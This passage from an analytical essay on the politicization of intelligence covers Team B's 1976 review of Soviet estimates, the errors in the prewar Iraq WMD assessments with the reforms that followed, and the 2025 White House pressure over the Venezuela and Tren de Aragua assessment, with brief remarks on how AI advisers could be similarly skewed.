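Team B's main criticism was that American analysts engaged in "mirror-imaging," assuming that Soviet leaders thought as American leaders did. The agencies relied mostly on "hard" data from satellites and listening devices, which show what weapons a country has but not why it built them. Team B argued that nobody can interpret such data without some view of the other side's aims, and that analysts who never state that view tend to fall back on their own country's values. American officials thought that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and that missiles were useful only to deter it, so analysts assumed in their estimates that Soviet leaders thought the same.

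Team B made a serious criticism of the agencies' estimates and supported it with examples. The agencies had repeatedly written that competition from the civilian economy would limit Soviet military spending, but the panel found little evidence for this in the estimates. It also noticed that the agencies' judgments about the cost of Soviet missile defenses had shifted between 1967 and 1972 as American policy on missile defense changed. It called this "a strong circumstantial case" of political influence. So Team B was itself accusing the agencies of politicization, although it conceded that there was no proof anyone had ordered the judgments.

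The panel replaced the agencies' unstated assumptions with explicit ones of its own. It drew on Russian history, communist doctrine and Soviet military writing to argue that Soviet leaders sought superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It then explained away most of the evidence that might have contradicted this view. Soviet leaders had usually backed down in confrontations with the United States, which the panel attributed to temporary weakness. The panel believed them when they told their own people that socialism would triumph worldwide, but treated their milder private remarks to Westerners as attempts to influence foreign opinion. It saw their arms control negotiations as a way to compete more effectively. Each reading was possible, but together they meant that almost nothing Moscow did could have proved the panel wrong.

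The panel treated missing evidence in a similar way. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of solving that problem within ten years. Team B pointed to large Soviet research programs on detecting submarines by means other than sound, such as magnetism or wakes. Given so much effort, it found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems in secret.

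A simpler explanation was that the research had not succeeded. Heavy spending shows only that a government wants something. A search that finds nothing cannot make a hidden system more likely, and it leaves the odds unchanged only if the system would have been impossible to spot. The argument was therefore flawed whatever Soviet laboratories had achieved. The panel had a better argument when it said that the agencies understood the research too poorly to rule out success for a decade. It recommended a new review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality" about the outcome, though nobody had applied that standard to the panel itself.

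Soviet military spending could also be read in two ways. In May 1976, the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defense spending. Its earlier error was large, and the panel was right to stress it. Team B took the new figure as further proof that the military got priority for Soviet resources. But the correction did not change the CIA's count of Soviet weapons. According to the State Department, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Ford that the agencies had underestimated Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet efficiency. A country that pays twice as much as expected for the same missiles may be more determined than it seemed, but its economy is also weaker.

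### What Soviet records showed

Much better evidence became available after the Cold War. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) checks American estimates of Soviet missiles against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official who had worked on the defense industry.

Accuracy was especially important because a missile silo is a small, hardened target. Analysts measure accuracy by "circular error probable", the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads land. In 1974, the agencies put it at about 470 meters for the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads. The accuracy panel challenged this figure, and National Intelligence Estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400 meters. The true figure was 650 to 700 meters.

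If misses scatter as usually assumed, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance *R* of its target is 1 − 2^−(*R*/CEP)². The table below uses the illustrative assumptions that a warhead must land within 400 meters to destroy a silo and that nothing else goes wrong.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Chance with one warhead | Chance with two warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | NIEs after 1976 | 50% | 75% |
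| 470 m | Agencies' estimate in 1974 | 40% | 63% |
| 700 m | Soviet records (upper figure) | 20% | 36% |

Both American figures made the missiles look far more dangerous than they were, and the revised one was further from the truth. Podvig thinks the revision mattered little by itself. The agencies made a bigger mistake after the Soviets began testing improved missiles in October 1977. They estimated the new missiles' accuracy at 220 to 280 meters, but Soviet records put it at roughly 350 to 430. In 1981, an NIE reported that two Soviet warheads had about a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying an American silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991.

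The Backfire bomber was more clearly Team B's own mistake. Analysts disagreed about whether the plane was meant for targets near the Soviet Union, such as Western Europe and China, or could also threaten the United States. Estimates of how far it could fly out and return without refueling ran from about 1,850 to 2,800 nautical miles. The panel thought this dispute missed the point, since the planes had refueling probes and the United States counted on refueling its own FB-111 bombers for strikes on the Soviet Union. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tankers and had practiced refueling very little, but argued that the planned fleet looked too large for nearby targets alone. It forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984. *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006) quotes a count of 235 for that year.

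The panel also expected the Soviets to press ahead with the SS-X-16, a road-mobile long-range missile. It worried that the Soviets could turn the shorter-range SS-20 into an SS-X-16 by adding a third stage. According to Podvig, the Soviets found the SS-X-16 unsatisfactory and agreed during arms control talks to eliminate it.

Podvig found that the Soviet missile program of the 1970s was mainly meant to let the country strike back after an attack. The Soviets spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles, early-warning radars and electronics that could survive radiation. They also designed a much more accurate guided warhead, but did not deploy it on the missiles of that period. Podvig does not call the buildup benign, and weapons programs cannot show everything that leaders believed. But they are a better guide to Soviet plans than doctrine alone, and they contradict the claim that Moscow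 was building a force to fight and win a nuclear war.

### The 1976 estimate and the leaks

After finishing their first drafts, the panels formally met the agencies' analysts three times. The Senate committee found that the technical panels had a useful exchange with the agencies, while the discussions about Soviet objectives were less conclusive. But the accuracy panel, one of those the committee praised, had helped move the estimate in the wrong direction, which shows that a civil, expert discussion can still end in error when both sides lack the key facts.

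The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with Pipes's much better-known team. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official whom Mitchell quotes, compared the contest to "putting Walt Whitman High versus the Redskins," a suburban high school against Washington's professional football team. Stansfield Turner, who succeeded Bush at the CIA, thought the agency's analysts had taken extreme positions in self-defense. Both men spoke for the side under attack, but the committee also criticized the mismatch and blamed the agencies for it.

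The panel delivered its report on December 21, 1976. Five days later, *The New York Times* cited a view that Team B had turned the official estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76, "around 180 degrees." The Senate committee rejected that view. The estimates had started to become more pessimistic before Team B existed. The 1974 estimate said that the Soviets would seek "some degree of strategic advantage" if they could, and the 1975 estimate raised the possibility that they wanted superiority. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, the 1976 estimate mentioned Soviet thinking about winning wars but still judged both sides' forces by American ideas of deterrence.

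The panel had more influence later. Podvig credits it with shaping estimates of Soviet intentions, and the next NIE in the series said the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war." But Team B's effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet buildup, which was persuading many people in Washington at the same time.

Bush and the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had told participants not to talk to the press. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, said that Team B's members were "leaking all over the place," according to Mitchell. The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible for the leaks, which made the panel's case public while the evidence on both sides remained secret.

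### The Senate report and the case for Team B

The Senate committee approved of asking outsiders to review the estimates, but complained that the board and the CIA director had drawn the objectives panel from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion," so that its outcome was "predetermined." It also faulted the panel for spending so much effort on old estimates, when the board and the director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The committee recommended more competing analysis by panels with a broad range of views, and estimates that set out disagreements openly. It wanted the agencies to tailor their work to the needs "but not the views" of different policymakers.

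Three senators added their own opinions. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that the agencies could already record dissents and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Wallop defended the panel. Their best argument was that the official estimates had been wrong for years, always in the same direction. In a 1964 NIE, analysts saw no reason to think that the Soviets wanted to match the American number of long-range missiles. In later estimates, they conceded only as the missiles appeared that the Soviets might want parity, and then an advantage. Disagreement had mostly ended up in footnotes. If the purpose was to find out why an institution kept making the same error, Moynihan thought it sensible to ask people who had not made it. He suggested that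 a similar team in 1962 would have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap," the earlier, mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead. He also expected anyone who disliked a panel's findings to call it biased, whoever sat on it.

Wallop objected that the committee had refused to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought nobody could judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate. This was a fair criticism in 1978. Soviet records have since supplied some of the missing answers. They show that Team B overcorrected a real tendency to underestimate the Soviet Union, and that the agencies then overestimated it too. In the early 1980s, the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have about 10,000 warheads on land-based long-range missiles by 1988, but the Soviets planned for no more than 6,500.

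Pulcini shows that Team B followed partly from a decade of dissatisfaction under three presidents, as leaders asked for judgments about Soviet intentions that the old estimates were poorly designed to give. Scholars have usually treated it as a maneuver by Ford to calm opponents of arms control. Her account makes the demand for a second opinion look much more reasonable, but it does not excuse how the government chose the people who gave it. Pulcini herself calls the exercise "overtly politicized" and its output biased.

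### What a hand-picked panel can tell its reader

Moynihan was right that skeptics can find faults that insiders miss. Readers can check each of Team B's arguments, and some were good. But the team's overall verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears to be, because its members would probably have reached it whatever the intelligence showed.

A president needs to know how a panel was chosen before he gives weight to its conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a panel of known skeptics would call the estimates too mild 95 percent of the time if they were too mild, and 80 percent of the time if they were not. A reader who started with even odds should raise the probability that the estimates were too mild to only 54 percent after hearing that verdict. If a more balanced panel would say so 80 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent when it was false, the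 same verdict should raise the probability to 80 percent. Team B explained how its members were chosen at the front of its report, but a leader may never learn that his AI adviser has been given a hawkish persona.

Mitchell, who studies argument and debate, argues that a contest of this kind also needs an outside judge and an agreement to wait for the verdict. In 1976, the CIA director both oversaw the experiment and issued the official estimate under review, and the leaks reached the press before the contest formally ended.

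The government did not appoint a second hand-picked panel, which could have made the first more informative. It could have given the same files to experts known to think the Soviet threat exaggerated, and asked them whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more modest than estimated. Any point that both panels conceded against their own leanings would have deserved particular trust. The same would hold for AI advisers with opposing instructions.

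## Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 2002 to 2003, and the reforms that followed

Before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, their leaders told the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, and American officials also said he was rebuilding a nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, found no significant stockpiles and no attempt to revive the nuclear program after 1991.

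Two American inquiries investigated how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, published its findings on Iraq in its 2005 *Case Study*. Both found that people inside the government had doubted the main pieces of evidence before the war. Those doubts were lost at different points between the raw reports and the public claims.

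### The aluminum tubes

In 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. On April 10, it told senior readers that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program."

The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, disagreed the next day because the tubes were only half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. By May, the department's analysts had a better explanation: Iraq had used such tubes to build 81-millimeter rockets, and inspectors had found more than 66,000 of them at an Iraqi factory in 1996. In August, the department set out its case in eight pages. The walls of the tubes were 3.3 millimeters thick, compared with about 1 millimeter for known aluminum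 rotors. Iraq could have adapted the tubes, but its engineers would have had to develop their centrifuge all over again.

Over the next year, the CIA issued at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding to its original argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read or respond to them. CIA director George Tenet testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002, when it was almost a year and a half old. That same month, the CIA gave a stack of its own material to outside contractors, who delivered a paper supporting the CIA's view one day later. The contractors had not discussed the data with any other agency.

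The Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented in the NIE of October 2002, explaining why they thought the tubes were probably for rockets. But the NIE attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies." Of the four agencies involved that analyzed evidence from every kind of source, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency supported the theory, while Energy and INR disagreed. The drafters got their majority by counting two more agencies, which mainly collected intercepted signals and satellite images.

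In the public version, the CIA wrote that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, without mentioning that these included the government's own nuclear experts. Officials told the Senate committee that naming the agencies might have shown Iraq which cover story would be believable. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that administration officials also played down the dissents in the months before the war. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.

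### Curveball

An Iraqi who had sought asylum in Germany told German intelligence that his country was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans refused to let Americans question him, but they passed his claims to the Pentagon's human intelligence service. From early 2000, that service circulated the claims under the code name Curveball. It called itself a mere "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was telling the truth.

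American analysts grew more certain of his story over time. In December 2000, they attributed it to "a single source" and wrote that they could not confirm Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three such agents. The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate presented the mobile plants as fact.

Three other sources had each supplied one report on mobile facilities, which made Curveball's account look confirmed. One of them took back his story after the war. Another came from an Iraqi exile group, and the CIA had judged him a fabricator by May 2002. The Pentagon's intelligence service issued a warning about him that month but never recalled his report, so analysts used it in the NIE.

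People who dealt with Curveball had raised doubts early. An American officer who met him in May 2000 noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, but that much of his reporting was probably true. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used at one site, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites.

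The CIA's operations officers recorded many of these concerns in messages about how foreign services were handling Curveball. The biological weapons analysts at WINPAC, the agency's weapons center, saw the messages, but analysts at other agencies did not. None of the concerns appeared in the NIE. On February 4, 2003, the officer who had met Curveball emailed his worries to supervisors at the CIA. The next day, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. Powell had spent days trying to remove weak evidence from his speech, but nobody had told him about the doubts.

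### The uranium report

A foreign intelligence service told the CIA in three reports, the last in March 2002, that Niger had agreed to supply Iraq with 500 tons of uranium a year. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, thought Niger was unlikely to be willing or able to do so. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to investigate. Officials in Niger denied any deal, but a former prime minister remembered an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he believed had wanted uranium. Most analysts thought Wilson's findings made the original reports slightly more credible, while INR thought they supported its doubts. Vice President Dick Cheney had asked about the reports, but his CIA briefer did not tell him what Wilson had found.

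The National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) called such claims "highly dubious," but its objection appeared about 60 pages away, in an annex on the aluminum tubes. The Senate committee concluded that this was an accident. Staff had split INR's text while rearranging the document, and INR's analysts did not notice.

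A few days later, the CIA persuaded the White House to take the claim out of a speech President Bush was to give in Cincinnati. Tenet telephoned the deputy national security adviser, and CIA staff sent two faxes explaining that the evidence was weak. The same week, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents that supposedly recorded the sale. An INR analyst remarked on the "funky" embassy stamp almost at once, and in January he told colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA had received copies in October, but one of its offices filed them without showing them to the agency's analysts.

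In his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, Bush attributed to the British government the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Tenet had received a draft the day before and passed it to an assistant unread. Another CIA official discussed the sentence with a White House official, but both men recalled that the CIA official was worried about exposing a secret source, not about whether the claim was true. In March, the IAEA found that the documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forgeries. U.S. officials then learned that France, which had seemed to confirm the story, had relied on the same papers.

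The misplaced objection and the unread draft look more like carelessness than manipulation. But less than four months before the speech, the CIA had told the White House in writing why it distrusted the claim.

### The classified estimate and its public version

In September 2002, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons because they expected to vote soon on going to war. No agency had proposed one. The drafters finished it in three weeks, though an NIE normally takes months. On October 4, three days after the NIE appeared and about a week before Congress authorized the use of force, the CIA published a white paper for the public, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Officials had started work on the white paper in May, after a White House meeting. In the autumn, they replaced its summary with a declassified version of the NIE's main conclusions.

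The government later released much of the classified summary, now available as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). Its differences from the public version were easy enough to see that the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* showed them by marking the words missing from the public version.

| Subject | Classified summary | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
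| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programs | Omitted |
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some agents | Iraq has some agents, which it could deliver "potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, though "we have little specific information" | "Probably" a few hundred metric tons |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department disagrees, by name | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
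| Nuclear program | INR disagrees, in two paragraphs | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding it |
| Unmanned aircraft | Air Force intelligence disagrees that its main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents |

Paul Pillar, the official in charge of the white paper, told the Senate committee that he had removed "we" only for style. He did not know whether the paper would name an author, and without one, readers could not tell who "we" were. Pillar later wrote about how small edits can politicize intelligence, and he has said that he regrets his part in the paper.

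The editors could have removed "we" without making the judgments sound more certain. They changed "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" in the classified summary to "Saddam probably does not yet have nuclear weapons" in the public one. They added "probably" to this reassuring judgment but no similar word to the alarming one about biological weapons. This made the threat sound greater, though it does not prove that they intended to mislead.

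The classified NIE also overstated what the agencies knew. Both summaries contain the words "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." Two CIA analysts told Senate staff they would have preferred a qualifier such as "we assess," according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's report. An INR analyst pointed out that many readers read only the summary. But the committee judged that more time would not have corrected the estimate's basic errors, since most analysts said they would have reached the same conclusions.

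### A second channel in the Pentagon

On Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda, the agencies did not give senior officials the answer they wanted. The CIA saw scattered contacts between the two but no evidence that they had cooperated on attacks such as those of September 11, 2001. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, had set up a small team after those attacks to reread old intelligence on terrorist networks. In the summer of 2002, members of his staff prepared a briefing that described a much closer relationship.

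The staff presented the briefing to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and then to Tenet in August, and to senior White House aides in September. The White House version included a slide criticizing how the intelligence agencies assessed such evidence, which the staff had left out of Tenet's briefing. It also listed as a known contact an alleged meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers. The intelligence agencies doubted that the meeting had happened, and the 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that it had.

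In February 2007, the Pentagon's Inspector General reported that Feith's office had produced and circulated "alternative intelligence assessments," some of which contradicted the agencies' consensus. He found this inappropriate, though not illegal or unauthorized, because the staff had not clearly shown readers where they departed from the consensus. Feith replied that his staff had been criticizing intelligence, as policy officials should, rather than producing it.

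Feith was right that officials should be free to challenge analysts, and the agencies' record on Iraq's weapons shows why. But White House aides heard the criticism of the agencies' methods at a briefing where the agencies could not answer it. A staff member who quietly changes an AI adviser's source list could give a leader a similarly one-sided picture.

The Feith briefing is also evidence that analysts could resist pressure. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senate staff that the agency's terrorism analysts had known the Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted firmer conclusions about al-Qaeda, but had not changed their assessment. Feith's staff bypassed analysts who would not give the conclusions those leaders wanted.

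### Downing Street's comments on the British dossier

On September 24, 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. John Scarlett, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), Britain's senior body for intelligence assessments, was in charge of the text. Prime Minister Tony Blair's staff commented on the drafts by email and memo. An inquiry later made many of these messages public, so readers can compare what the aides asked for with what changed.

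Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, sent Scarlett a list of suggestions on September 17. One concerned a claim that Iraq's forces "may" be able to use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Campbell pointed out that this was weaker than the wording in the summary. Scarlett replied that his staff had tightened the language, and the published text read "are able." Scarlett maintained that the stronger wording matched the intelligence. Campbell also asked whether the dossier could state that Iraq had "secured" uranium from Africa. Scarlett refused because the intelligence supported only "sought."

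Two days later, Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, objected to a sentence stating that Saddam would use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Powell thought it supported the argument that Iraq would be dangerous only if someone attacked it, and suggested a redraft. Scarlett's team removed the condition, so the published dossier described Saddam as willing to use the weapons. This change was more serious than the one to the 45-minute claim, because readers no longer learned that an invasion might provoke the attack the government was warning against.

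Other aides tried to make the dossier seem more authoritative. In his FPRI essay, Rovner quotes Daniel Pruce, a press officer, who wanted to issue it in the JIC's name to make it "more interesting to the media." Pruce also wanted the government to advertise as much as possible that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence. Rovner's oversell model predicts this kind of behavior.

In January 2004, Lord Hutton, a judge investigating the death of the government scientist David Kelly, rejected a BBC report that the government had probably known the dossier's 45-minute claim was wrong. But he said Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and the JIC. In July 2004, a second inquiry, led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found no deliberate distortion. But Butler considered it a serious weakness that the dossier left out warnings about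 how thin the evidence was. He also thought it should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining what kind of weapons it meant, which were probably short-range battlefield munitions. He judged that the British claim about uranium was well founded, because it rested on intelligence other than the forged documents.

The longest inquiry, under the retired official Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, but concluded that the government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified. In his foreword, Blair had written that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. According to Chilcot, the JIC should have told Blair that the intelligence did not establish this.

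The inquiries largely cleared Blair's aides because Scarlett had the final say over the text and had turned down some of their requests. He may have thought each change was defensible by itself, but every one he accepted on these points made Iraq sound more dangerous.

### Did pressure cause the errors?

The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Its chairman had appealed for witnesses at least nine times, and staff had interviewed more than 200 people. None of the analysts asked said that anyone had pressured them over those weapons. The commission agreed, and blamed poor evidence and poor analysis.

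The committee's Democrats disputed this and saw ample evidence that officials had intimidated analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. Some of that evidence is in the committee's report. One INR analyst described how an under secretary of state berated him for changing the wording of a speech about Cuban biological weapons, and later asked to have him removed from the subject. The analyst kept his job. Members of a team that reviewed the Iraq intelligence for the CIA had also heard complaints that repeated questioning was a form of pressure, but would not name those who had complained.

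Asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a weak test, because few would admit it and someone who has absorbed a leader's outlook may not know. Slate's *The Big Idea* accused the commission of clearing the administration by defining politicization narrowly, as changing a judgment under pressure to reach a particular conclusion. This is not entirely fair, since the commission also considered a broader definition that included slanting analysis to please policymakers. But the accounts it heard were less reassuring than its conclusion. WINPAC analysts told it that managers rewarded judgments that fit the consensus and discouraged others. The Energy Department rejected the theory about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. One official explained that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

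The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to two WINPAC analysts who lost their posts after challenging the agency's conclusions. One of them had questioned Curveball. This is strong evidence that managers punished dissent, but both men made their case in late 2003, after the invasion, so it is not direct evidence of why analysts wrote what they did in 2002.

Pillar and Rovner argue that the pressure was indirect. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Pillar compared the administration's preferences to a strong wind blowing steadily in one direction. Rovner's best evidence is that the estimates became bolder in mid-2002, as the White House began to campaign for war. Earlier estimates had put Iraq's chemical stockpile at no more than 100 tons, but the NIE raised the upper limit to 500. According to Rovner, the drafters had no new information and took the figure from the size of Iraq's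 stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) was more cautious, finding that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had influenced the agencies.

Some of the errors began before the campaign for war. The CIA adopted its theory about the tubes in April 2001, more than a year before the campaign and before the September 11 attacks. By October 2001, analysts had also begun to treat Curveball's claims as established. In the case of the tubes, analysts seem to have applied some of the pressure themselves. A Pentagon rocket engineer whom CIA analysts consulted in January 2003 told Senate staff that one of the analysts "had an agenda" and had tried to steer him toward ruling out that the tubes were for rockets.

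Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails* that poor reasoning was the main cause of the intelligence failure. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors for years, so it was plausible that it was hiding weapons again. But analysts never seriously asked what they would expect to see if it were not. They interpreted each ambiguous report according to what they already believed, then counted it as further confirmation. Jervis also pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had such weapons, though no one in their governments wanted them to. American analysts had also resisted pressure over Iraq's alleged ties to al-Qaeda, the issue on which that pressure was strongest.

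Jervis's account explains especially well how analysts reasoned about the wall in Curveball's story. They treated an image that contradicted him as evidence of Iraqi deception, and by that reasoning no image could count against him. Team B had made the same mistake about Soviet submarine detection, but in the Iraq case the error came from the agencies' regular analysts, whom nobody had picked for their views.

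Jervis is therefore more convincing about why analysts believed that Iraq had the weapons, while Pillar and Rovner better explain why analysts expressed so little doubt. Jervis conceded that the approach of war discouraged analysts from questioning their conclusions. Pillar's own testimony also supports this distinction. He was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia during the commission's inquiry, and the commission reported that the officer in that post described a "zeitgeist" created by officials' focus on Iraq's weapons. The same officer told the commission that he did not see how the available intelligence could have led analysts to a different conclusion.

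The two explanations can also reinforce each other. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the agencies did not seriously reconsider their judgments. Analysts who expected deception could explain away the lack of stockpiles, and a government preparing for war had no reason to ask them to think again. Institutional pride also played a part. By March 2005, ten months after the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports, WINPAC had still not published a revised assessment of Iraq's biological program.

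Pillar also argues that the NIE did not lead to the war, because the administration had already made up its mind. The sequence of events supports him. Officials commissioned a white paper for the public months before anyone asked for a full estimate, and the request for the estimate came from senators. When one of them remarked that the president did not have an NIE on Iraq, Tenet replied that he saw the president every morning.

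That reply also points to a weakness in Pillar's argument. The president had been receiving short articles on Iraq in his daily brief, and the commission found them even less nuanced than the NIE. It warned that a "daily drumbeat" of reports can seem like growing confirmation, even if they all come from the same source. Bush may not have needed the NIE because the agencies had already given him the same mistaken picture in these articles. Their work also influenced the members of Congress who had to vote and the public that had to be persuaded.

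Officials also made claims that went beyond the agencies' assessments, and better analysis alone would not have prevented that. When the committee finished its investigation in 2008, its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, concluded that the administration had often presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent," as quoted in FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

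### The reforms

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, a job previously held by the head of the CIA. The act also required the new director to ensure that analysts considered alternative explanations, to have someone review finished analysis for objectivity and sound method, and to appoint someone to hear analysts' complaints about politicization.

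The director's office turned these requirements into analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which it issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysts must also follow nine rules of method, several of which address mistakes made over Iraq. They must describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain their judgments are and why, and separate evidence from assumptions. They must also consider alternatives and point out when a judgment differs from an earlier one. The directive fixes the meaning of words of likelihood, defining "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent.

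A companion directive, ICD 206, covers sources. Analysts must cite the reports they use and describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as his motives or his access to the information. In important papers, they are also supposed to summarize the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. Such a summary in the 2002 NIE would have had to reveal that the judgment about mobile weapons plants depended mainly on one man, Curveball, whom no American intelligence officer had been able to question properly. The rule would have helped only if the people who knew about his problems had reported them. The National Intelligence Council therefore began asking the agencies that collect intelligence to evaluate their own sources before it completes an estimate.

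The council also began to set out disagreements more openly. INR's dissents in 2002 show why it matters where a dissent appears. The classified summary included INR's view on the nuclear program, but INR's doubts about the uranium story appeared only in an annex, and the white paper included neither.

The complaints role went to an analytic ombudsman in the director's office, who can advise analysts, mediate disputes and open inquiries. The CIA had had its own ombudsman for politicization since the early 1990s. He examined the work on Iraq and concluded that analysts had been under more pressure than ever before in the agency's history, but that the pressure came from the volume and urgency of the work and had not skewed their judgments. His example suggests that an ombudsman may help little when analysts sincerely believe the conclusion their leaders want.

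These rules apply only to what the intelligence agencies write, not to a speechwriter who uses a claim after the CIA has objected to it or a policy office that assembles its own briefing from raw reports. They also depend on the Director of National Intelligence, who enforces the standards and employs the ombudsman. In 2025 the director removed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council after an unwelcome assessment. It is not yet known how well similar rules would work for AI advisers.

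## The 2025 Venezuela assessment and pressure on US analysts since then

In early 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The council answered that it was not. A senior aide then asked for a rewrite, but the council kept its conclusion. The Director of National Intelligence later dismissed the council's acting chair.

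### The question and the statute

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a "foreign nation or government" invades or threatens to. According to NPR's *U.S. intelligence memo says Venezuelan government does not control Tren De Aragua*, earlier presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. President Trump wanted to use it to deport alleged gang members quickly. Since a gang is not a government, he needed to show that a foreign government was behind it.

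Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, supplied the question within days of the inauguration. Curlee, who ran intelligence programs on the National Security Council staff, passed it on. She writes that the question matched the conditions in the Act almost word for word. Anyone who knew the Act could see which answer the White House needed, although officials may properly ask whether the facts meet a legal test.

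The council finished its assessment on February 26. It found that Venezuela's government did not control the gang, though the FBI partly dissented, according to Savage, Barnes and Haberman of *The New York Times*. Trump invoked the Act anyway in a proclamation dated March 14, *Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act* (Federal Register, 2025), which declared that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime." The administration then flew about 137 alleged members to a detention center in El Salvador.

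### Kent's emails

On March 20, the *Times* revealed that the council had contradicted the president. The Justice Department opened a leak investigation the next day. On March 24, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, sent the article to Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and several others. He told them to "rethink" the assessment and asked for a new one by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense." He argued that sending gang members to the United States was a hostile act "even if" Venezuela's government was not directing what they did there, but the president's proclamation depended on the claim that it was.

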